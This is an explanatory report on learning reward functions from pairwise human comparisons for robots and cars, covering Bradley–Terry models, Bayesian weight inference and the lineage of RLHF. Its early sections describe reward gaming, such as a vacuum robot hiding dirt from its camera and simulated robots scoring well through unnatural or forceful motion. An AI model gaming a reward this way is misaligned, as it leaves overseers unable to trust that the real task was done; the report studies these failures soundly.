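# Learning rewards for robots and cars from pairwise comparisons, and what RLHF took from that work

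## Why robots are taught by comparison

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot, a car or a simulated machine how to behave. A person watches two movements, such as two ways of handing over a cup, and picks the better one. A program uses a series of these choices to estimate a numerical rule for scoring behaviour, and the machine learns to move in ways that score well. Research on the method goes back to about 2011. A closely related procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later helped turn language models, the programs behind chatbots, into assistants.

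### A car changing lanes

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway. Many times a second, its software reads the state, which is the position and speed of the car and of the vehicles nearby, and chooses an action, which is some amount of steering, throttle or brake. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from when the car closes on the lorry to when it has passed. A segment is a clip of a second or two from that trajectory. The car's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Under one policy, the car might wait for a wide gap in the next lane, while under another it might take the first gap that fits.

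To improve the car's driving, an engineer needs a way to measure it, and a reward function does this by giving behaviour a number, higher for better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setup for cars, in which every step from one state to the next earns a reward and a trajectory's score is the sum of those rewards. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, records the rewards and adjusts its policy to raise the expected sum. Many reward functions are weighted sums of features, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as speed or distance to the nearest car. The designer must choose which features to include, since anything left out has no effect on the score, and decide how much weight to give a kilometre per hour of speed relative to a metre of clearance.

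### What goes wrong with a hand-written reward

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles, making no progress along the highway. A penalty for changing lanes can deter weaving through traffic, but Knox and colleagues, who found one in a published reward function, noted that it also discourages the car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian or an unpredictable driver. Such a term rewards a habit that usually goes with good driving, rather than the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues found terms of this kind in at least 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving.

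The same group ran a simple check. In one imaginary trajectory the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. They could work out both scores for nine of the published reward functions, and seven of the nine rated the crash higher. None of the nine penalised collisions heavily enough to rule out a car that crashes more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, on the group's rough estimate of how such a teenager drives. (One of the nine came from a racing video game and was never meant for real roads.)

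Even careful designers can get a reward wrong. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons. First, a machine can collect the reward without doing the job: a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for a clean floor, and detects dirt only through its camera, may cover the dirt instead of removing it. Second, the reward often has to guide learning as well as define the goal, and it is hard to balance the two. Third, some events, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, require an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms. Fourth, when several aims compete, nobody may know how much weight each should get.

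Even experts can struggle to set reward weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a small simulated landing task. An expert had watched pairs of landings and picked the better of each. Five participants could see, pair by pair, how their weights scored the two landings. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and the policies trained on their final choices landed on the pad 20% of the time. The standard error was also 20 points, which is what one success and four near-total failures would produce. The other six also saw a single number for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall, and their policies landed on the pad 63% of the time. The groups were tiny, but all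 11 participants were in effect fitting weights to comparisons by hand, which a program can do instead.

Language models can now write the reward as well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested several systems that do this and found that the rewards they generate and revise typically far outperform human-written ones. High scores did not guarantee good behaviour, though. Of 67 learned policies on a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, nine exceeded 75% of the benchmark's own reference reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. In another simulation, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms, and still scored well. The finding is only suggestive, because there were no other raters and both had worked on the study, but it fits the older evidence. Automation has made rewards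 easier to write, but a person still has to look at the behaviour and judge whether it is what they wanted.

### Why not show the robot what to do?

In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. Nobody has to write the reward function by hand, but the method needs a good demonstration. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) give moving a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre as two tasks that are hard to demonstrate. An arm with seven joints, like the one Palan and colleagues used, can move in more independent ways than many hand controllers can command, so the operator has to control its movements a few at a time. Few drivers can swerve well on demand at motorway speed, and asking them to try would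 be unsafe.

Better equipment has made it somewhat easier to demonstrate tasks to robots. *DexDirect* (2026) gave ten participants the same time budget on each of three interfaces for teaching a robot five tasks that need a dexterous hand. Two remote-control systems yielded 28 and 151 successful demonstrations, while guiding the arm directly by hand yielded 481. With the weaker remote-control system, no participant succeeded in demonstrating how to wipe a whiteboard or type on a keyboard. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) also found hand-guiding the most efficient method, and found joysticks less efficient once users had to coordinate several directions of movement and rotation. But hand-guiding requires safe physical access to the robot and a user physically able to guide it. Demonstrations are therefore less of a problem for an arm on a workbench, but they remain difficult for a car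 or any other machine the teacher cannot safely hold.

A second objection to learning from demonstrations is that people do not always want a machine to act as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that users tend to prefer a car that drives significantly more defensively than they do. Even a flawless recording of such a user's lane changes would teach the car the wrong style. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that more than one reward function can generally explain the same demonstrations, and that a system trained on them struggles to outperform the demonstrator. Someone who compares two lane changes from the passenger seat judges the car's driving directly, without needing to be able to drive that way.

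### Comparing and scoring

The person could also give every lane change a mark out of ten. Whether marks are more informative than choices depends on how reliable the marks are. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each participant to either give numbers or pick the larger of two items, then turned the numbers into rankings and counted the mistakes.

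| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
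| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the figures for those tasks measure disagreement between people. Comparing did better on every task, though sometimes only slightly. Part of the time saved may come simply from each choice covering two items.

Robots are probably taught by comparison because people don't score on a consistent scale. Two raters may give the same clip a seven and a five, and one rater's scores may drift over an afternoon. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image study that needed eight extra experiments to bring the scores from seven sessions onto one scale. Raters don't need a scale to say which of two clips is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues say in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that they used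 comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially on simulated robot tasks.

Comparisons may have only a modest advantage over ratings for judging movement. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested both methods on computer-generated gestures that accompany speech. Comparing was about six seconds faster per page, and the two methods led to very similar conclusions. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated machines and did not generally find it difficult. Ratings are therefore a workable alternative, and the case for comparisons depends more on their consistency across people and sessions than on proof that ratings fail.

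Comparisons can also capture preferences that a hand-written reward leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips and were shown each clip's total under the task's hand-written reward, to use as a tiebreaker. On some pairs, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect.

Each answer, however, carries very little information. In *APReL*, a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) give the example of choosing between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down, which provides at most one bit. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, and only if every question splits the remaining ones evenly and the person never makes a mistake. Palan and colleagues describe preferences as more accurate than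 demonstrations but less informative, and they use a few demonstrations to narrow the search before the questions begin.

### From choices to numbers

People do slip, mostly when two options are close. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, builds this into a formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of trajectories A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

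Suppose a smooth lane change has a reward of 3 and an abrupt one has a reward of 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person will pick the smooth one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If the rewards were equal, the probability would be 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap in its favor widens. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it.

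Reward learning uses the formula in reverse. The program starts with the answers and searches for the reward function that would have made them likely. Chess ratings use the same idea, with game results in place of choices and playing strength in place of reward.

### The loop

Teaching the car by comparison then takes six steps.

1. **Choose what to learn.** The designer decides whether the answers should yield a reward function or shape the policy directly. For a reward function, the designer also chooses between a few weighted features and a neural network.
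2. **Infer it.** The program works out which candidate reward functions fit the answers so far. Before the first answer it has only a starting guess, which may come from demonstrations.
3. **Choose a query.** From the many pairs of lane changes it could show, the program picks one whose answer should teach it a lot.
4. **Ask.** The person watches both and chooses. The program updates its estimate and prepares another question.
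5. **Train.** Reinforcement learning, or a planning algorithm, finds a policy that scores well under the learned reward.
6. **Check.** Someone tests whether the car now changes lanes as the person wanted.

The system infers the reward, asks a question and receives an answer, then repeats this cycle many times. Some systems train the policy only after the questions end, while others train it throughout so that new questions show the car's latest behaviour.

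RLHF follows much the same loop. Kaufmann and colleagues define it as reinforcement learning in which a person in the loop defines and refines the objective, instead of an engineer fixing a reward function in advance. Their definition includes corrections, ratings and plain language as well as comparisons, but people mostly use the name for the deep-learning work that began in 2017 and later extended to language models.

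Preference-based reinforcement learning predates the term RLHF, which came into use only around 2021. Two groups independently introduced it in 2011. In July 2017, Sadigh and colleagues presented their method for choosing which comparisons to ask people to make, tested on simulated driving. Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning the same year. This report examines what RLHF took from the earlier research and what its developers worked out for themselves.

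## Deciding what the comparisons should teach

When a passenger prefers one lane change to another, the answer covers only two trajectories, and the designer has to decide what the program should learn from it about all the others. The program can rank whole policies, and learn that a policy of waiting for a wide gap is better than one of taking the first gap. It can rank the actions available in each state, and learn that holding the wheel straight is better than steering left when a van is close behind in the next lane. It can assume the passenger has a target policy in mind and try to infer it. Or it can estimate a reward function and search for a good policy in a separate step.

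In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues sort the methods into three classes. Some learn a policy directly, some learn a preference model that ranks actions or states without giving them values, and the rest learn a utility function, the survey's term for a reward function estimated from preferences. The survey also separates methods by what the person compares. To compare two trajectories, a person only has to judge how they turned out, but the program must then work out which moments led to the preference. Comparing two actions takes more expertise, because the person has to foresee where each will lead.

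### Ranking whole policies

In swarm robotics, many cheap robots work together. An engineer usually knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate its part. In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, proposed a loop for this situation in which the expert only has to judge:

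1. The robot runs a policy.
2. The expert places the run in order among the earlier ones.
3. The program fits a score that reproduces the expert's order.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them and picks the next one to show.

The program has no ready-made features such as distance to the goal. It groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster. If u is that list of shares and w is a list of weights, one per cluster, the score of the run is

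J(u) = w · u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

A policy's score is the average score of the runs it produces. To find the weights, the program solves

minimise F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · u(better) − w · u(worse) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The optimization looks for the smallest weights that put each preferred run at least one point ahead of the run it beat. Where that is impossible, ξᵢ measures the shortfall on comparison i, and C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. A cluster that no run has visited gets a weight of zero, so the score alone gives the robot no reason to try anything new. The 2011 method therefore adds a bonus for behaving differently from the runs already shown.

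Akrour and colleagues tested the loop in simulation, with a program in place of the expert. In one task, a robot had to cross a maze using eight short-range infrared sensors, and the program preferred runs that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, while a search that used the expert's preferences directly, without a learned score, needed 140. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score made the search about ten times faster. It did not help on a small grid, where a search for novelty alone found the best policy first. These demonstration counts also understate the expert's work, because fully ordering 39 runs settles 741 pairs.

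In the maze, the advantage disappeared when the program scored the 121 weights of the robot's neural network instead of the robot's behaviour. A slight change in those weights can make the robot turn right instead of left at an obstacle, which changes everything it does afterwards. Because the expert's preferences depend on the robot's behaviour, the score has to depend on it too.

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, cut the expert's job to one comparison per round, between the new run and the best one so far. They also replaced the novelty bonus with a more principled rule for choosing what to show. Many different weights fit the answers at any point, and each set gives the new run and the current best a score. The rule takes the higher of the two scores under each set of weights, then averages:

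EUS(u) = average over w of max(w · u, w · u(best))

EUS stands for expected utility of selection. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely and the current best run scores 5 under both. A new run that scores 6 under both has an EUS of 6. Another new run that scores 9 under the first set and 2 under the second has an EUS of (9 + 5)/2 = 7, because the expert can keep the old run if the new one turns out worse. The rule picks the run with the EUS of 7, although its average score is only 5.5.

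Averaging over every possible w takes too much computing, so APRIL fits the weights just twice. One fit, w⁺, adds the assumption that the expert will prefer the new run, and the other, w⁻, adds the opposite assumption. The approximate rule is

AEUS(u) = w⁺ · u / F(w⁺) + w⁻ · u(best) / F(w⁻)

averaged over the runs a policy produces. F is the quantity minimised above, and it is larger when an assumed answer is hard to square with the earlier ones. Dividing by it gives an unlikely answer less influence.

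Akrour and colleagues tried APRIL on two simulated tasks. In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the cancer problem, a policy sets a patient's monthly drug dose. A program answered the queries without error. With no expert demonstration, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning started from a demonstration and was faster, finding the best policy in two rounds on the cancer task and about seven on the mountain car.

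People do make mistakes, and Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, built them into the model. The program no longer settles on one set of weights. It keeps a posterior over all of them, and it assumes that a person can err only when two runs are close. Let z be the score of run A minus the score of run B. If the gap is wider than some threshold δ, the person always picks the better run. Inside the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls in a straight line to 50% as the gap closes. The program does not know δ, so it averages over all values from 0 to a maximum M, which gives, for gaps smaller than M,

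P(A preferred to B) = ½ + (z / 2M)(1 + ln(M / |z|))

With M = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the person picks the better run about 92% of the time. If the gap is M or more, the person never makes a mistake, whereas the Bradley–Terry model always leaves some chance of one.

| Task | Comparisons needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 |
| Keeping a simulated bicycle upright | 15 |
| Reaching the target behaviour on a 25-cell grid | 30 |
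| Nao, a small humanoid robot, reaching a target pose (13 states) | 10 |
| Nao, a harder pose (20 states) | 24 |

A simulated labeller answered the questions in the pole, bicycle and grid tasks. Akrour and colleagues do not report who or what answered them for Nao, and the two Nao figures are averages of only five runs. The low counts also depend on information that did not come from the answers. Before the first question about the pole, the program had already used 33,000 recorded steps to learn how the cart moves, and one of its nine features was close to the balanced position.

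On the grid, the simulated user made more mistakes when the program underestimated the user's competence. A program that gives the answers little weight learns slowly, so it keeps showing poor runs that are hard to tell apart, and the user makes more mistakes comparing them. If people behave the same way, a program that assumes frequent errors could partly cause them.

### Ranking the actions in each state

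Chess players annotate games with marks such as "!!" for an excellent move and "??" for a blunder. The marks show which moves are better, but not by how much. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues used this example in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) to motivate a method that learns to rank the available actions in each state. They had published a first version in 2011.

To compare steering left with holding straight in a traffic situation, their program would simulate both many times. Each simulated run, or rollout, starts with one of the two actions and then follows the current policy. If the rollouts that start with steering left do better by a statistically clear margin, the program records a preference for steering left in that state. It gathers these preferences from a sample of states and uses them to train a classifier for every pair of actions. In a new state, the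 classifiers vote and the policy takes the winning action. The program then repeats the rollouts with the improved policy.

An earlier method also used rollouts, but it learned from a state only if one action clearly beat all the others. That happens less often as the number of actions grows. In a pendulum-balancing task with nine actions, the earlier method could use 27% of the sampled states, while the ranking method found at least one clear preference in 78%. On the mountain car, the figures were 15% and 54%. As Fürnkranz and colleagues added actions, the earlier method produced good policies less often, while the ranking method's success rate stayed about the same.

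No person answered queries in these experiments. On the pendulum and the mountain car, the preferences came from an ordinary numerical reward, so that the two methods could be compared on the same tasks. A person could not easily have supplied the preferences instead, because a single round in the largest setting, with 17 actions, 200 sampled states and 200 rollouts for each action, takes up to 680,000 simulated runs.

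For the cancer task, Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked treatments instead of giving them a numerical reward. Earlier researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60, which the group considered arbitrary. In their ranking, a treatment that the patient survives beats one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both, a treatment wins only if it does at least as well on both final tumour size and peak toxicity. When one treatment shrinks the tumour more and the other is less toxic, the program leaves the pair unranked. A reward function cannot leave a pair unranked, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. On 200 virtual patients, the learned policy ranked better on death rate than four fixed doses and a random one.

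### Inferring the policy a person has in mind

In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, treated the person who answers the queries as having a hidden target policy. The program shows two short runs that begin in the same state, and the person picks the one closer to what the target policy would do. Let d(A) be the expected distance between run A and the target policy's own runs from that state, added up step by step over states and actions. Then

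P(A preferred to B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, and σ sets how noisy the answers are. Each candidate policy implies a probability for each answer. The program multiplies these probabilities together, and by a prior that favours small parameter values, to get a posterior over policies. The posterior has no simple formula, so the program draws a large sample of policies from it and uses the most probable one.

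The posterior also helps to choose queries. The program can draw two plausible policies and query a state where they behave differently, or it can choose the query whose answer should change the posterior most.

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: the mountain car, a pole on a cart, a bicycle, and a two-link robot that swings itself up into a handstand. The clips lasted 10 or 20 steps, except on the bicycle, where they lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding. The program learned the target policy on all four. It learned the handstand from the answers to only 25 random queries, so choosing queries more carefully could help little. On the mountain car, 50 queries chosen for their effect on the posterior worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

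A simulated labeller gave every answer, using the same distance measure that the learning program assumed. The tests therefore show that the inference works when the program's model of the person is correct, but there is reason to doubt that people judge this way. A plain distance measure treats deviations of the same size alike. By that measure, a car that passes the lorry half a metre wider than the target policy is as far off as one that passes half a metre closer, but most passengers would prefer one to the other.

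### Learning a reward function

Despite its name, the policy score from 2011 and 2012 is close to a reward function. It gives each cluster of sensor readings a weight, and a run's score is roughly the average weight of its readings. Averaging a reward for each step over the run would give the same result. The survey therefore classes the score as a utility function, even though Akrour and colleagues used it to rank policies. They noted that it could carry over from one type of policy to another because it does not depend on how the policy is built.

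Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) tested that kind of reuse on a real robot in *Active Reward Learning*. They asked a person for ratings instead of comparisons because a comparison provides only one bit. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a single quantity such as loudness, enough to tell apart about 3 to 15 levels. Because people rate inconsistently, they included that noise in their model.

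The robot was an arm with a five-fingered hand, and it had to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. It could not see the box. The reward model took the forces at the fingertips as its features and predicted what rating the person would give. For this it used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases each prediction on the most similar examples and becomes less certain as the examples get further away. Learning went as follows:

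1. The robot made 15 grasps.
2. The reward model scored them, and a standard reinforcement learning method used the scores to improve the policy.
3. The program picked out the grasp most likely to beat the best one rated so far. If the person had not yet rated it, and the model's uncertainty about it was more than three times the estimated noise in the ratings, the robot repeated the grasp and the person rated it.
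4. The program updated the reward model and looked for another grasp to ask about. When none qualified, the robot began the next batch.

Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of 150 grasps, and the robot learned a good grasp in each. The person gave 6 ratings in the first trial and 12 in the second. The third took 27 because a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find another way to hold the box. With a simple hand-written reward based on total fingertip force, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it level.

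They then gave the robot a wooden pestle, which had a different shape, and reused the reward model from the first trial. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably without any new ratings, so the six ratings of box grasps were enough for both objects. This was only one trial, and the pestle was about as thick as the box. Still, the policy for the box would not have worked on the pestle, because the fingers needed different positions to produce similar forces. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) kept the ratings and developed a new rule for choosing which grasps to ask about.

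Experiments on a simulated arm with 100 adjustable parameters supported the same conclusion as the maze. When Daniel and colleagues predicted ratings directly from the parameters, they had not found a good solution after 50 queries. Predicting ratings from the arm's movements worked significantly better.

### Weighing the choices

The main argument for a reward function is that it separates what the person wants from how the machine achieves it. A reward learned from lane changes on a dry road can still apply when the car is towing a trailer, although the car will need a new policy. The designer can find that policy with any standard reinforcement learning or planning method, without asking people the same questions again. Reusing the reward only works if its features still mean the same thing in the new situation; for example, fingertip forces that suit a box of metal bars would be a poor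 guide to holding an egg.

A ranking of policies needs fewer assumptions. Preferences don't have to add up step by step, the person doesn't have to be able to put a value on every outcome, and two policies can remain unranked. But a list of which policies beat which can't be used to judge an untried policy, so the program has to generalise in order to search for better ones. Akrour and his co-authors did that with a numerical score, which brought back some of the assumptions that a pure ranking avoids.

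Action rankings are easy to use once learned, because the machine takes the top-ranked action. They suit problems such as cancer treatment, where any numerical weighting of the aims would be arbitrary. Learning them requires either a simulator that can restart from any state or an expert who can foresee the consequences of a single action. Inferring a target policy lets people judge short clips, but someone has to choose sensible starting states. Wilson and colleagues started their bicycle close to upright, because from most other positions it falls whatever the rider does.

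The early experiments do not show which choice works best with people. Akrour and colleagues report that the programming-by-feedback method needed 2 comparisons to balance the pole and 15 for the bicycle, while the target-policy method needed roughly 15 and 20. But the two groups used different features, simulated labellers and clip lengths. Among these experiments, a person is known to have given feedback only in those on grasping and in a check on the simulated arm, and that person gave ratings rather than comparisons.

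The reward function nevertheless became the usual choice, and Sadigh et al. (2017) and Christiano et al. (2017) both learned one. Direct preference optimisation, a later method for language models, again trains the policy straight from the comparisons.

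## Turning a person's answers into a reward function

In robotics, the usual reward function is a weighted sum of a trajectory's features, R = w · x, where x lists the features and w their weights. The program estimates the weights from the person's answers. A feature can add up over the trajectory, such as the distance covered, or describe the trajectory as a whole, such as the smallest gap to another car. Bıyık and colleagues allow both kinds in their APReL library because people compare whole trajectories.

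A few answers cannot fix the weights exactly, so the program keeps a posterior, which gives every candidate set of weights a probability. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × chance that a person with weights w gives this answer

The Bradley–Terry model supplies the last term. The program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Three candidate drivers

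Suppose a passenger cares about two features, progress and clearance from other vehicles, and the program considers three sets of weights equally likely. It shows the passenger two lane changes, A and B. A makes 2 units more progress but leaves 2 units less clearance. One set of weights describes a hurried passenger, with 0.9 on progress and 0.1 on clearance. Under those weights, A's reward is higher by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, so the chance of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or 0.83.

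The passenger picks A. The program then shows a milder trade-off, in which C makes 1 unit more progress than D but leaves 1 unit less clearance. This time the passenger picks D, the more cautious option.

| Candidate | Weights (progress, clearance) | At first | Chance of picking A | After "A" | Chance of picking D | After "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
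| Balanced | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cautious | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

To get the hurried driver's 0.55, the program divides 0.83 by the sum of the three chances, 1.5. The passenger's choice of D only partly reverses this increase, because C and D are closer together and a hurried driver would pick D fairly often by mistake. If the program had instead repeated the first question and the passenger had picked B, the probabilities would be 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26. Someone who gives opposite answers to the same question probably has no strong preference, which fits the balanced driver best.

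The order of the answers doesn't matter because the program only multiplies their likelihoods together. This multiplication assumes that each answer depends only on the weights. If a passenger gets bored or becomes more cautious halfway through, the program will average the early and late answers as if the passenger hadn't changed.

### When the weights can take any value

Real weights can take any value, so the program cannot list every candidate. It can draw a large sample from the posterior instead, often with the Metropolis algorithm:

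1. Start with any set of weights.
2. Propose a small random change.
3. Score the old and new weights by multiplying their starting probability by the chance of every answer so far.
4. Move to the new weights if they score higher. If they score lower, move with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
5. Record the current weights and return to step 2.

The program runs thousands of rounds and discards the earliest ones. In the rest, weights appear roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The program can average them to get a best estimate, or use their spread to measure the remaining uncertainty.

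Sadigh and colleagues used a log-concave distribution over the weights, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Such a distribution has a single peak, so the sampler cannot get stuck on a minor peak far from the main one. With the Bradley–Terry model, the distribution stays log-concave when the reward is a weighted sum, but generally not when the reward is a neural network. This is one reason roboticists have kept using weighted sums.

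### Beyond hand-coded features

A weighted sum has few numbers to learn, but someone has to choose the right features. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 30 features, chosen in consultation with aerospace engineers, for three simulated flying tasks. Its simulated labellers judged flights by some of those same features, so a perfect reward was possible in principle. With real people, there is no guarantee that the features cover what they care about. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm, new to a factory floor, that has no feature for a chair's orientation. If people prefer upright chairs, more answers will not help that robot, because it will attribute the preference to whichever of its features happens to vary with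 the chair's orientation.

The program can learn some of the features itself. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a driving reward that combines hand-coded features with one computed by a small neural network. The same comparisons trained both the network and the weights, and the extra feature improved predictions of people's choices. Each question can also gather more information. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* reports that asking people which features they liked, as well as which option, led to accurate rewards with fewer comparisons. However, those tests used one-step choices among images and texts, not robot movements.

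A Gaussian process, which Daniel and colleagues used to predict ratings of grasps, allows a reward to rise and fall along a feature. A car could then score best at a moderate speed, whereas a weighted sum that includes speed itself can only favour faster or slower. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, adapted the method to comparisons. Before any answers, they take the rewards of two trajectories with features x and x′ to be related by

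k(x, x′) = e^(−θ‖x − x′‖²)

The kernel is 1 when two trajectories have identical features and falls towards 0 as their features move apart, at a rate set by θ. The full version subtracts a term that fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero. An answer shows only which reward is higher, so the exact posterior has no simple formula. The method approximates it with another Gaussian process centred on the most probable rewards.

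They first tested the method with a simulated labeller on a driving task with four features and a throwing task with two. The hidden reward functions were either weighted sums or quadratic functions of the features. They drew five of each type at random and asked up to 200 questions. When the hidden reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted the answers better than a weighted-sum model, whose accuracy varied widely between runs. When the hidden reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

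Ten people then taught a real robot to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person secretly gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each method learned a reward function from 15 answers per person, and the robot then played the shot with the highest reward under each function.

| Reward model and questions | Accuracy on new questions | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
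|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The accuracy figures come from only five test questions per person, so the gap is about six answers out of 50. The ratings differ more because a weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the robot's range, so it can never be highest at a target in the middle. A designer who knew where the targets were could have fixed this by adding the distance to each one as a feature. The Gaussian process made that step unnecessary, but a designer still has to supply a few good features, because the computation becomes heavy as their number grows.

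Neural networks can learn from raw states, without hand-coded features, but they have many more parameters to fit. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the mini-golf paper, puts the number of comparisons they typically need in the tens of thousands. That is too high for simple tasks, since Christiano and colleagues trained reward networks for simulated robots on 700 human comparisons per task, though this is still far more than the 15 answers per person that each mini-golf model learned from.

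### How people make mistakes

All these methods need a model of how people choose, and the model can be wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the rewards of two trajectories differ by 10, a person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of picking the worse one. People press the wrong button more often than that, and a single slip could almost rule out the correct weights.

A simpler model assumes the same error rate, say 10%, on every question where one option is better. In the example, the answer "A" would then change the probabilities of the three drivers to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. This limits the effect of any single wrong answer, but it ignores how far apart the options are, so the probabilities would be the same if A and B were almost identical. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined the two models by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry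 model, so the error rate never falls below 5%.

People can also say that two options are about equal. One way to model this is to add a threshold δ, so that a reward has to be clearly higher before the person is likely to pick it. If z is the reward of A minus the reward of B, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − z)) and P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + z))

and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, the balanced driver would give that answer to the first question 46% of the time, and each of the others 29% of the time. Hearing it would raise the balanced driver from 0.33 to 0.45. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that allowing this answer can make learning more efficient. It also spares people from inventing a preference they don't have.

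### Do people judge reward or regret?

In each of these models, the person compares the total reward in one clip with the total in the other. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people consider more than the reward within the clip. In one of its examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other clip, a car that is already about to hit the wall swerves and escapes with a scrape. The summed reward favours the speeding car, because only the swerving car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, but most people would probably prefer the swerve.

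Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible. Let V(s) be the most reward the car could still expect from state s if it drove perfectly. When the outcome of each action is certain,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

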